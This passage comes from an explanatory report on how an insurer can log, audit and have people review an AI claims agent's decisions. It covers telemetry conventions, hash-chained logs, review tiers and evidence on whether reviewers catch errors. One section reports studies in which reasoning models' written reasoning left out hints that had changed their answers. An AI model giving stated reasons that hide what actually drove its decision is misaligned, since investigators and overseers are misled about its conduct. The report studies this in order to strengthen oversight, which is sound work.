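The standard identifier that Drupal's developers want to use comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for the data that software records. OpenTelemetry calls the record of a single operation, such as one call to a model, a span. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has fields for the conversation, the tool call, the model requested and the model that responded. The two models can differ, for example when a company requests a general name that its supplier points to a newer version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework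 spans* adds the agent's identity and version, if the software makes them available.

By default, however, software that follows the conventions doesn't record the model's instructions, inputs or outputs, and recording the contents of tool calls is also optional. OpenTelemetry gives sensible reasons, including storage costs, privacy rules and the need to restrict who sees customers' data. For production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes of data, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. An insurer that kept the default settings would know which model handled D-5208 and how long it took, but would have no record of the agent's answer or the page of the report it read.

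The conventions also have no standard name for a human approval. OpenTelemetry lists eight operations, such as running a tool or invoking an agent, and a company that wants to record a reviewer's approval has to define its own operation. The omission is reasonable for a project that began with engineers' needs, but it means the investigator can't use standard telemetry to answer questions about review.

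The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June, and that this repository had no official release as of 21 August.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a broader standard, ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft that Europe's standards bodies circulated for comment, suggests that a log entry can include a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. One example of an event type is a user overriding the system. The draft has a section on events that human oversight should trigger, and it requires logging functions to let people trace connected events when this is needed to manage risk and is technically feasible.

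Under the draft, the organisation must base its choice of which events to log on risk and justify that choice in its technical documentation. It must also specify what the system does if logging fails, for instance because memory is full. ISO and IEC acknowledge that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The insurer might have had no reason to record failed page conversions until the first one led to a wrongful refusal.

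A European standard, prEN 18229-1, will connect this work to the AI Act. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers storage, retention, log protection and regular reassessment of which events to log. Its contents list, like Article 12 of the Act, mentions the people involved in review only for remote biometric identification. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the ISO/IEC standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one sets out how it relates to the law. Neither standard was final in June. The catalogue lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 for publication in June 2027, less than six months before the Act's first high-risk duties apply.

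### How a hash chain exposes an edit

In a dispute, the insurer also has to show that nobody changed the record after the complaint arrived. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). The same data always gives the same hash, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share a hash.

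In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it. If *H* is the hash function, *r*ᵢ the contents of record *i*, and ‖ means "joined end to end", then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

1. The software starts from an agreed value, *h*₀.
2. It joins *h*₀ to the contents of record 1 and hashes the result to get *h*₁.
3. It joins *h*₁ to the contents of record 2 to get *h*₂, and continues in the same way.

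If someone edits record 2 to hide the missing page, a checker who recomputes its hash gets a value that doesn't match the stored *h*₂. If the editor replaces *h*₂ as well, record 3 fails the check, because its hash depends on the old *h*₂. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, also numbers the records in sequence, so its checking software can report whether a break comes from a gap in the numbers, a wrong link to the previous record or altered contents.

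An administrator who controls the entire log can get around this. She can edit record 2 and recompute every hash after it, leaving a consistent chain. For a million short records, this takes an ordinary computer only seconds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust an operator that runs the log within its own systems.

The remedy is to store the latest hash where the administrator can't change it. If the insurer sends that hash to an outside party every midnight and she rewrites the chain in September, the rewritten chain won't match the hash from 9 March. She could still alter a record between 10:52 and midnight on the day of the decision, so sending the hash more often would leave her less time. A backup account that she also administers would not count as outside.

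The outside party can be a storage service that blocks changes for a fixed period, a public append-only log or a company that issues trusted timestamps. *Mandato* (2026) aims to use timestamps and seals from a provider qualified under eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic trust services, so that the sealed checkpoints have a legal presumption of integrity. Some designs use a blockchain, which helps if the parties don't trust any single outsider. A customer and an insurer could probably both accept an independent timestamping company, which is simpler than a blockchain.

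### Proving one record among a million

With a simple chain, an outsider checking one record needs access to the records between it and a lodged hash, which may belong to other customers. A Merkle tree removes the need for this access. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. The insurer then lodges the root.

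With eight records, proving that record 3 is in the tree takes three other hashes:

1. The checker hashes record 3 to get *h*₃, joins it to *h*₄ and hashes the result to get *h*₃₄.
2. She joins *h*₁₂, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, to *h*₃₄ and gets *h*₁₂₃₄.
3. She joins *h*₁₂₃₄ to *h*₅₆₇₈ and gets the root, which she compares with the one the insurer lodged.

Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one record among a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The insurer would take about 100 weeks to make a million decisions at its current rate. An ombudsman could verify D-5208 against the root for that whole period without seeing another customer's claim.

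*MemMark* (2026), which deals with the long-term memory of AI agents, stores each record's proof with the record once the tree is complete. A surviving record can then be checked against the lodged root even if other records have disappeared. Chains and trees also work well together. *Mandato* chains individual records and then builds a tree over each batch.

All of this protects only the records that reach the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, because a recorder can't guarantee that it receives every event. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify completeness. The two are compatible if completeness in *Mandato* means that nobody has removed a record from the log, since hashing can't reveal an action that an agent took through a route the log didn't cover. A valid hash also doesn't show that a record is true. If the document reader had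 wrongly reported that it converted both pages, the chain would have preserved that false entry.

The insurer can reduce the first problem by setting the payment and letter systems to act only after the log confirms that it has stored the decision record. But when the log fails, payments stop too. This seems acceptable for household claims, which can wait an hour, but a hospital would need a way to continue in an emergency and record the action afterwards.

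### Running the model again

An investigator needs most of these fields because giving the agent the same claim again may produce a different answer. A language model usually picks each piece of its answer partly at random. Some suppliers let users set a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

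Turning off a model's randomness doesn't guarantee that it will give the same answer each time either. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The main cause was that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. A different order slightly changes the rounding, which can make the model choose a different word, and the answers diverge from there. When the researchers rewrote the software so that the group size no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical.

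A company can therefore replay an answer exactly if it runs its own model with specially written software and keeps the old version. Most companies rent a model from a supplier, who may have changed or withdrawn it by the time a customer appeals, so the insurer has to save the agent's answer when the agent gives it.

Repeated runs are still useful for testing a possible cause, as long as the model is available and the insurer kept the original inputs. The investigator could run D-5208 a hundred times with page 2 missing and a hundred times with it present. If the agent refused the claim 96 times without the page and 3 times with it, she would have good evidence that the missing page mattered. She still couldn't prove what happened in the original run, but she could tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. The EU's Court of Justice has said that this kind of explanation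 may be acceptable.

### Why the stated reason may not be the cause

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer can omit something that influenced the answer, so an investigator can't assume it fully explains how the model reached its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint made a model switch to the answer it suggested, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the models gave other reasons for their answers.

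METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported a more encouraging result later that year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It used hints that were too complicated for the models to exploit without writing out some of the work. The models' reasoning then nearly always showed that they had used the hint.

The two findings are compatible. If an agent handling an insurance claim has to compare dates across four documents, its written reasoning probably contains much of the actual work. The written reasoning is least reliable for simple cues that take no working out, such as a customer's foreign-sounding name or postcode, which are the influences an investigator looking for discrimination most needs to find. Both studies used models from 2025, so their percentages may not apply to newer ones.

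The insurer should still keep the written reasoning, since it can contain clues such as "page 2 is unavailable, continuing". But the record should label it as part of the agent's output, which is why the field in D-5208 is called "stated ground". Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning. The record should note this too, because a summary is one step further from what the model computed.

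### How much to keep, and who may read it

A record detailed enough to reconstruct a decision may contain a customer's bank details, photographs of her home and a note about an illness. It also holds information about staff, such as the fact that reviewer 6 spent 70 seconds on the claim. Anyone who stole the log would get all of this information at once.

Storage is cheap for a company of this size. At 5 megabytes per decision, 10,000 claims a week produce 50 gigabytes, or 2.6 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of €0.02 per gigabyte per month, each year of records would cost about €52 a month to keep. Cost is a stronger reason to keep less when a system handles video or millions of decisions a day, and ISO and IEC note that logging can also slow a system down. For the insurer, privacy and the effort of protecting the data are better reasons to keep less.

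Redacting personal details before anything enters the log gives the best protection against theft but permanently destroys evidence. If the insurer strips out postcodes, nobody can later check whether they influenced refusals. For consequential decisions, it is usually better to encrypt the full contents, store them separately from the ordinary telemetry, and delete them when the insurer no longer needs them.

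A record deleted from a hash chain looks like tampering. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by hashing a fingerprint of the record's contents instead of the contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted contents, keeps the rest of the row and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still passes its checks, and the outcome of the decision remains on record.

The fingerprint can reveal the original data if that data was short. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone holding the hash of a customer's date of birth could hash every possible date and find the match almost instantly. The usual solution is to add a long random number before hashing and delete that number along with the contents. Even then, the remaining row may be personal data if its claim number still leads to a named customer, so deleting the contents may not meet the insurer's duty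 to erase data.

An organisation may eventually want to delete whole rows too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes either keeping the Merkle roots and proofs for the deleted records or accepting a date before which nobody can verify the log as a whole. The second option is simpler and seems fine once decisions from before that date can no longer be challenged.

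The insurer might settle on the following rules.

| Record | What it contains | How long to keep it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Timings, errors and identifiers, but no customer data | 60 days | Engineers |
| Decision record: contents | Inputs, agent's output and the reviewer's screen, all encrypted | While anyone can still challenge the decision | Auditors, and staff handling that customer's complaint |
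| Decision record: outline | Times, versions, outcome and hashes | One year longer than the contents | Auditors |
| Governance records | Approvals, thresholds, roles and old versions of instructions | Until nobody can challenge any decision made under them | Auditors and the risk owner |

The insurer may have to keep governance records the longest. If the agent used version 31 of its instructions for two years, the insurer needs that text until the last refusal from those two years can no longer be challenged. Deleting it two years after its release would leave the insurer unable to explain recent decisions.

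The system should also record who reads the log, since an employee could otherwise look up a neighbour's claim unnoticed. The insurer has to be careful how it uses reviewers' recorded times. If managers discipline anyone who takes less than two minutes, reviewers may leave files open while they do something else, and the times will no longer measure how long they spent reviewing.

### How records usually fail

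The most common gap is probably missing inputs. An insurer saves the agent's answer and a link to the customer's file, assuming that the file shows what the agent was given. By the time of the appeal, staff have added letters, corrected the address and replaced a blurred photograph, so the link leads to a different set of documents. The insurer can avoid this by keeping each version of a document and storing the version number and hash in the decision record. It needs to keep the old versions because a hash can show that a document has changed but can't restore it.

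Unrecorded versions cause a similar problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that suppliers change models' weights, safety filters and built-in instructions after release, while the companies that use them change their own prompts and document collections. A log that records only the model's brand name may therefore cover several systems. The insurer can record the version its supplier reports, but the supplier may change a safety filter without changing that version. Running the same fifty test claims every day would at least show whether the agent's behaviour had changed, and roughly when.

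An approval can also be nearly useless as evidence if the log omits what the approver saw. "Reviewer 6 approved, 10:52:30" would have been an accurate entry for D-5208. Without a copy of the screen, the investigator would have assumed that the reviewer had the plumber's whole report in front of her, and might have blamed her for missing the burst. By September the review screen might also have gained a red warning about missing pages, making her look even more careless. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* counts approval requests and snapshots of system state among the evidence worth protecting, alongside messages between agents and tool call results.

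Companies that don't practise reconstructing old decisions often discover such gaps only during a real dispute. Even a full copy of the screen shows only that page 1 was in front of the reviewer for 70 seconds, so the investigator still has to ask her whether she read it.

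## Choosing which decisions a person reviews, and designing the review

Reviewer 6 spent 70 seconds on a wrongful refusal, although a careful review takes six minutes. The insurer's ten reviewers have only 300 hours a week in total, so they can spend six minutes on each refusal only if the insurer keeps most other decisions out of their queue. It therefore has to choose which decisions they review before it designs the review.

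### Rating the decisions

The insurer first lists every decision its agent makes, including steps that staff may not think of as decisions, such as setting the deduction for wear on an old carpet. It then rates each decision on five points: how badly an error could hurt someone, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it affects, how often the agent gets it wrong, and how soon someone would notice an error.

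| Decision | Harm from an error | Can the insurer undo it? | Cases a week | Error rate | When an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €5,000 | A modest loss for the insurer | Partly, and slowly | 7,300 | 2% | Within a month, in the accounts |
| Pay more than €5,000 | A larger loss | Partly, and slowly | 900 | 2% | Within a month, in the accounts |
| Refuse a claim | A customer may be unable to repair her home | Yes, if someone notices | 1,800 | 2% | Only if the customer complains |
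| Send a file to an outside loss adjuster | The wrong company receives personal data | No | 400 | 0.5% | Perhaps never |
| Send an emergency plumber | An unnecessary bill of about €300 | No | 150 | 5% | The same day |
| Deduct for wear on damaged items | A customer gets about €15 too little | Yes, by recalculating | 4,000 | About 1%, but 100% if the price table is out of date | Perhaps never |

The error rate should come from tests on that kind of decision, because the rate for water leaks could be much higher than an overall rate of 2%. The last column is easy to forget, but it determines how long an error can go on. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The agent's developers learn of some mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients.

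*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper on AI in software security, also uses consequence and reversibility to decide how much autonomy a system should have. It adds time pressure, how easily someone can verify the result, and exposure to attackers. All three matter to the insurer because a burst pipe can't wait for a reviewer, software can verify a policy number but not the cause of a leak, and some claimants forge documents.

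### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has tied human involvement to ratings like these since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels. Level I decisions tend to have brief, reversible effects. Level II effects are short-term and likely reversible, Level III effects are ongoing and can be difficult to reverse, and Level IV effects are permanent and irreversible.

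Under the 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, systems at Levels I and II could decide without a person's direct involvement, but at Levels III and IV people had to intervene at specific points and make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive also covers systems that only assist an officer, so departments can't avoid it by adding an officer at the end.

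A department determines a system's impact level with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. A score of up to 25% of those points means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. Another 41 questions cover precautions, and earning at least 80% of the points for them reduces the risk score by 15%.

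Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. A 15% reduction for good precautions lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the 2023 rules, good precautions could therefore remove the need for a person to make the final decision. This is reasonable if the precautions catch wrong decisions, but some of them, such as privacy assessments, mainly serve other purposes.

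The questions about the decision and its impact carry 60 points together, only 36% of the total, so the worst answers to all of them would not reach Level III without points from other questions. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the lowest score, which can reward them for not finding out. An insurer that copies the scoring method could avoid both problems by automatically placing decisions with a severe impact in the top tier and by treating unknown answers as bad ones.

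The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments, set out in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), involved people at every level. At Levels I and II, people would help check the system's quality and could override it. At Levels III and IV, they would review its output for accuracy and appropriateness and make the final decision. Departments would also record overrides and use them to find problems.

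The insurer is right to put refusals in its highest tier. A wrongful refusal can be reversed, which alone would suggest Level II, but it becomes permanent if nobody notices it.

### Singapore's matrix

PDPC's framework uses a simpler method, a matrix of the severity of harm against its probability. Organisations use it to help decide whether a person should approve each decision, supervise, or not be involved, but the matrix does not assign one of these options to each of its four cells. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020) applies the method to product recommendations and concludes that they could run without human involvement, since a customer can ignore a bad suggestion.

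The difficult cells are the two where severity is high and probability is low, or the reverse. A wrongful refusal is severe but fairly unlikely. A wrong deduction for wear is trivial for each customer but almost certain while the price table is out of date. PDPC suggests considering other factors, including reversibility and whether a person can realistically take part.

The matrix measures harm to an individual or an organisation, so it has no axis for the number of people affected, but PDPC warns that some risks appear only at group level. Its example is a popular share-tipping algorithm that leads many investors to make similar trades at once, making the market more volatile.

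### Five kinds of checkpoint

The insurer sorts individual decisions into three tiers. Errors in the low tier are small and soon noticed. Those in the medium tier are individually modest but hard to undo, urgent or likely to repeat. Errors in the high tier could seriously hurt a customer or cost the company a lot. The agent as a whole stays in the high tier because it proposes refusals.

| Checkpoint | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier |
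|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Rarely worth a reviewer's time | For unusual cases that a rule picks out | The normal choice |
| Delay during which a person can stop the action | Usually unnecessary | Useful if waiting is cheap and someone is watching | Too weak alone, because the action goes ahead if nobody looks |
| Review afterwards | A small random sample | A larger sample, or every case if there are few | A second look at some approved decisions |
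| Aggregate monitoring | The main human check | Essential where one fault can affect many cases | Finds patterns that no single reviewer can see |
| Automated rule | Handles almost everything | Handles ordinary cases and sends the rest to a person | Enforces fixed limits but can't settle disputed facts |

Approval before action is best when an error would be serious, the facts need judgement and the customer can wait. It's the most expensive method, and it provides little protection if cases arrive faster than reviewers can read them.

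A delay takes less of reviewers' time because they need to act only when they object. It suits irreversible actions that aren't urgent, such as sending a customer's file to another company. The danger is that nobody looks at the case during the delay. The insurer should record whether anyone opened it, or it may assume someone was supervising when nobody was.

Reviewing an action afterwards makes more sense if it is urgent or easy to correct. Aggregate monitoring is better at finding faults that affect many decisions in the same way, and automated rules work best for facts that software can check exactly. The EDPS checklist supports this general approach, since it allows lighter oversight for low risks and calls for more formal, fail-safe processes for high ones.

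| Decision | Tier | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €5,000 | Low | Automated rule, then review of a random sample |
| Pay more than €5,000 | High | Approval before payment |
| Refuse a claim | High | Approval before the letter goes out |
| Send a file to an outside loss adjuster | Medium | Automated check against the approved list, then a one-hour delay |
| Send an emergency plumber | Medium | Automated limit of €500, then review the next morning |
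| Deduct for wear on damaged items | Medium | Approval of the price table, then aggregate monitoring |

A decision may need human review when the answer is no but not when it is yes. For example, an agent may send a plumber without asking a person, because an unnecessary visit costs €300 and a delay could flood a house. If the agent is about to turn down a request for a plumber, it should call a person immediately.

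### Thousands of small errors

The deductions for wear are the hardest decision to place. If the agent uses last year's price table and underpays 4,000 customers by €15 each in one week, they lose €60,000 in total. The week's 36 wrongful refusals, at an average of €2,000, cost customers €72,000, or €54,000 if a quarter of those refused appeal and win.

The totals are similar, but losing €2,000 does more harm because it can leave a family without a working kitchen. This is a good reason to keep the €15 deductions out of the high tier. They still need more attention than their size alone would justify, partly because almost nobody will appeal over such a small amount.

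Reviewing each deduction would be a poor way to provide that attention. It would take 400 hours a week, which is more than the whole team has, and reviewers would probably still miss the problem. If two competent valuers typically differ by about €40 on the same carpet, a figure €15 too low looks normal.

The error is much easier to see across many cases. Each week, a valuer could price 50 randomly chosen items without seeing the agent's figures. If the two sets of prices typically differed by €40 in either direction, with no consistent error, the average difference would usually be within about €6 of zero (40 ÷ √50 ≈ 5.7) and rarely more than about €11 away. A steady shortfall of €15 would stand out. The insurer should also compare deductions by region and type of customer, since an error that affects only one group might not show up in the overall average.

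Preventing the error is better still. A person can approve each new price table, and an automated rule can stop the agent from using one that has expired. One careful approval then covers 4,000 decisions a week. If a mistake still gets through, the insurer can use its decision records to recalculate every affected payment and refund the customers, including those who never complained.

### How deployed agents use people

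Pan and colleagues asked developers how organisations handle this. They received 306 survey responses between July and October 2025 and focused on the 86 that described agents in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. All the survey questions were optional, so the figures are based on fewer than 86 answers.

Of the 60 respondents who said how many steps their agent ran before a person intervened, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five. (The paper's abstract says "at most 10" instead of fewer than ten.) Of the 31 respondents who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% had people check the output, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many used more than one method.

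The 74% figure includes checks by experts during development, so it doesn't mean that people approve three-quarters of what deployed agents do.

At one company in the interviews, an agent recommends fixes for technical faults and engineers carry them out. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. The model scored its confidence in each answer, experts reviewed the low-scoring answers, and the teams checked a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a model can be confident and wrong. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow that people had set in advance.

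Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their own professional networks and events. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates for all agents. The data ends in November 2025, so practice may have changed since.

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of risk. An agent could make a payment at step three, or read 50 policy documents without doing any harm. The insurer should therefore put its checkpoints before particular actions, not after every ten steps.

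### Catching an error that began earlier

A checkpoint just before the final action can come too late for the reviewer to see what went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through, which would be step 9 of a 50-step run.

In 72% of the failed runs, information in the record contradicted the error before the failure. No agent acted on it in 88% of those cases, or about 60 of the 95 runs. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

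Anthropic's AI model Claude made these judgements by following a written protocol, and most of the tasks were benchmark questions, not office work. Wang and colleagues also studied only failures. Successful runs may also contain plenty of contradictory evidence, and warnings based on it would then often be false alarms.

Even so, the pattern closely resembles D-5208, where the record showed that page 2 had failed to convert and the agent carried on. The insurer can use separate software to collect such signs and put them at the top of the review screen. For long tasks, it can also ask a person to confirm the agent's plan before the work begins, while the plan is still easy to correct.

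### What the reviewer sees and may change

For a proposed refusal, the reviewer needs the customer's original documents, the relevant policy clause and a warning about anything missing. A summary by the agent isn't enough, because it may repeat the agent's mistake. The reviewer also needs information the agent never had, such as notes from a phone call. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch privacy regulator similarly advises that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, not just the algorithm's inputs.

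Ideally the reviewer would reach her own view before seeing the agent's, because, as Ghanem points out, someone who reads the machine's verdict first no longer judges independently. But hiding the verdict can be difficult. If every claim under €5,000 in her queue is a proposed refusal, she knows the agent's answer before she opens the file.

The insurer can hide the agent's reason instead. The reviewer reads the documents and records which exclusion applies, if any, and only then sees that the agent chose "gradual leak". If she found no exclusion, or a different one, the claim needs a closer look. For claims above €5,000, people review both payments and refusals, so the insurer can mix them in one queue and hide the verdict too. Recording an answer first takes the reviewer longer, so it makes most sense for high-tier decisions.

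Six minutes should be an average, not a limit. If one claim in ten takes 20 minutes, the other nine must average about four and a half minutes, and the insurer has to allow for this when planning the workload. A countdown on the screen would probably encourage reviewers to approve difficult claims just to finish them.

A reviewer needs more choices than approve and reject. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes checkpoints where people can give clarification or other input as well as permission. The insurer's reviewer should be able to pay the claim, change the amount, ask the customer for a document, or pass the file to a specialist. If she notices a fault that may affect other claims, she should be able to hold similar refusals until the operations owner has looked at the fault. Her role doesn't need the ability to change bank details or policy terms.

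Disagreeing with the agent should take no more effort than agreeing. If the software requires a written reason only when the reviewer reverses a refusal, she has an incentive to uphold the refusal when she is tired. The insurer could ask for a one-sentence reason whether she upholds or reverses it. Her decision should take effect without the model owner's consent, because the model owner may be judged on how often people accept the agent's proposals. If she is unsure, or a colleague disagrees with her, the team leader decides, and legal staff handle any remaining disputes.

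### When nobody responds

The insurer also has to decide what happens if a reviewer is ill or the queue is too long. Singapore's guidance for agents recommends refusing the action by default, which works for a payment above €5,000 because the money stays where it is until a reviewer is available.

The same default works less well when the agent proposes refusing a claim. The agent doesn't send the letter, so the customer isn't wrongly refused, but she isn't paid either. The claim should go to the team leader after two working days and to the head of household claims after five, and the customer should be told about the delay. Automatic refusal would penalise her for the reviewer's absence, while automatic payment would mean that dishonest claims could be paid whenever the queue was long.

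The World Economic Forum recommends setting escalation time limits that match the agent's speed. An agent ordering a carpet may be able to wait two days for approval, but one ordering an emergency plumber needs an answer within minutes. For urgent decisions, it's usually better to choose a safe default in advance than to rely on a reply arriving in time.

### When a second approver helps

Managers often respond to a serious error by adding another approver. This helps little if both reviewers make the same mistakes, for example because they rely on the same unclear evidence.

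Ghanem explains why with a formula from research on software reliability. For each case *x*, *b*(*x*) is the probability that the system makes an error and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses an error that is there. The probability that an error gets past both is

*P*(escape) = mean(*b*) × mean(*t*) + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the cases that confuse the system also tend to confuse the checker. Multiplying the two averages then makes the review look safer than it is.

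Suppose 10% of the insurer's 1,800 proposed refusals are hard, perhaps because the documents are long and badly scanned. The catch rate below is the share of wrong refusals that reviewers correct when they see them.

| Proposed refusals | Number a week | Wrong | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 1,620 | 1%, or about 16 | 75% | About 4 |
| Hard | 180 | 11%, or about 20 | 25% | About 15 |
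| All | 1,800 | 2%, or 36 | 70% if errors were spread evenly | About 19 |

Of the 36 errors, 19 get through, whereas the manager would expect 30%, or about 11, if she multiplied the averages. Ghanem calls the ratio of the actual figure to the expected one the coincident-failure ratio. Here it is 1.75, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the agent and the reviewer fail independently.

A second reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses would reduce the 19 errors to about 12. Multiplying the averages again would give only 3. Almost all the remaining errors are in the hard cases, so the insurer would do better to send those cases to a specialist than to have a second ordinary reviewer read all 1,800.

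Keeping two reviewers apart doesn't by itself make them independent, because they can still share blind spots. Ghanem cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

Two approvers can also make each other less careful, because each may rely on the other's check. The insurer can reduce this by hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second and giving each a different task. One might read the plumber's original report while the other checks the policy wording. In D-5208, a second person looking at the same screen would have seen the same single page. A short program comparing the number of pages received with the number converted would have been far more useful.

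Requiring a second approver for large payments helps prevent fraud, because one dishonest employee can't send money to a friend alone. This works even if both approvers are equally bad at spotting gradual leaks, as long as they don't collude.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Besides rotation and better-targeted checkpoints, the World Economic Forum recommends that reviewers practise on cases with known answers. It gives no trial results for these remedies, but researchers have tested some of the underlying ideas in other kinds of work.

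The reason to rotate reviewers is that attention fades. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock-like dial for rare jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour, and that regular breaks helped. This supports shorter spells of review, but it doesn't show that passing the same queue between equally tired colleagues would help. The insurer should therefore let reviewers alternate between reviewing and a different task, such as phoning customers. They shouldn't rotate too often, because people need time to learn what unusual claims look like.

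Some of the evidence for fewer, better-aimed prompts comes from medicine. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians were less likely to accept computer reminders the more they received, particularly when the reminders were repeats. The study was observational and did not test the effect of removing reminders. It still gives the insurer a reason to merge duplicate warnings and avoid putting a red banner on every file.

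More direct evidence supports practice on known cases. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues studied people searching images for targets, as airport baggage screeners do. They missed far more targets when targets were rare, and several attempts to correct this failed. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback helped, and the benefit carried over to later searches where targets were rare.

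The insurer's reviewers see a similar error rate, with about one wrong refusal in every 50. The insurer could copy the part of the experiment that worked by giving reviewers a ten-minute session each morning with 20 short summaries of old claims, half of them wrongly refused. Reading a claim file differs from searching an image, so the insurer would have to measure whether its own reviewers improved. For ten people, the sessions would take a little over eight hours a week, enough time for 83 careful reviews.

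## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

The insurer has assumed its reviewers correct about 70% of the wrongful refusals they see, but it has never measured this. Researchers have tested radiologists, recruiters, bankers and programmers on similar tasks, and many caught a far smaller share of the errors.

### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together did a task. In over 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, much as the insurer's reviewers do.

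On average, combinations of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large gain, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The results varied a lot, largely depending on which of the two was better at the task. The combination usually beat both when people were better, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own.

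Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% right | 73% right | 69% right |
| Classifying bird images | 81% right | 73% right | 90% right |

Out of every 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone got 73 right and 27 wrong. When a person made the final decision, the number right fell to 69, so people must have introduced four more errors than they corrected. For example, they might have corrected 9 of the AI's 27 errors and introduced 13 new ones. They still did much better than the 55 they would have got right alone, because they accepted most of the AI's right answers. With the birds, people corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell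 when to distrust the AI, which is consistent with both results.

The insurer's reviewers have less room to improve on the AI, which is right about 1,764 of the 1,800 refusals it proposes each week. If the reviewers wrongly reversed 2% of those correct refusals, they would introduce about 35 errors and would have to catch nearly all of the 36 wrongful refusals to break even. This calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, although a wrongful refusal usually does more harm.

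Most of the AI in those experiments was older, non-generative software. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the 1,955 results also included the AI working alone, and in those, people working with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two working alone.

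The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. But the two analyses reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies, so the conclusion is probably right. In the newer analysis, results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it supports having the insurer's reviewers do something other than repeat the agent's work.

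### Radiologists given wrong advice

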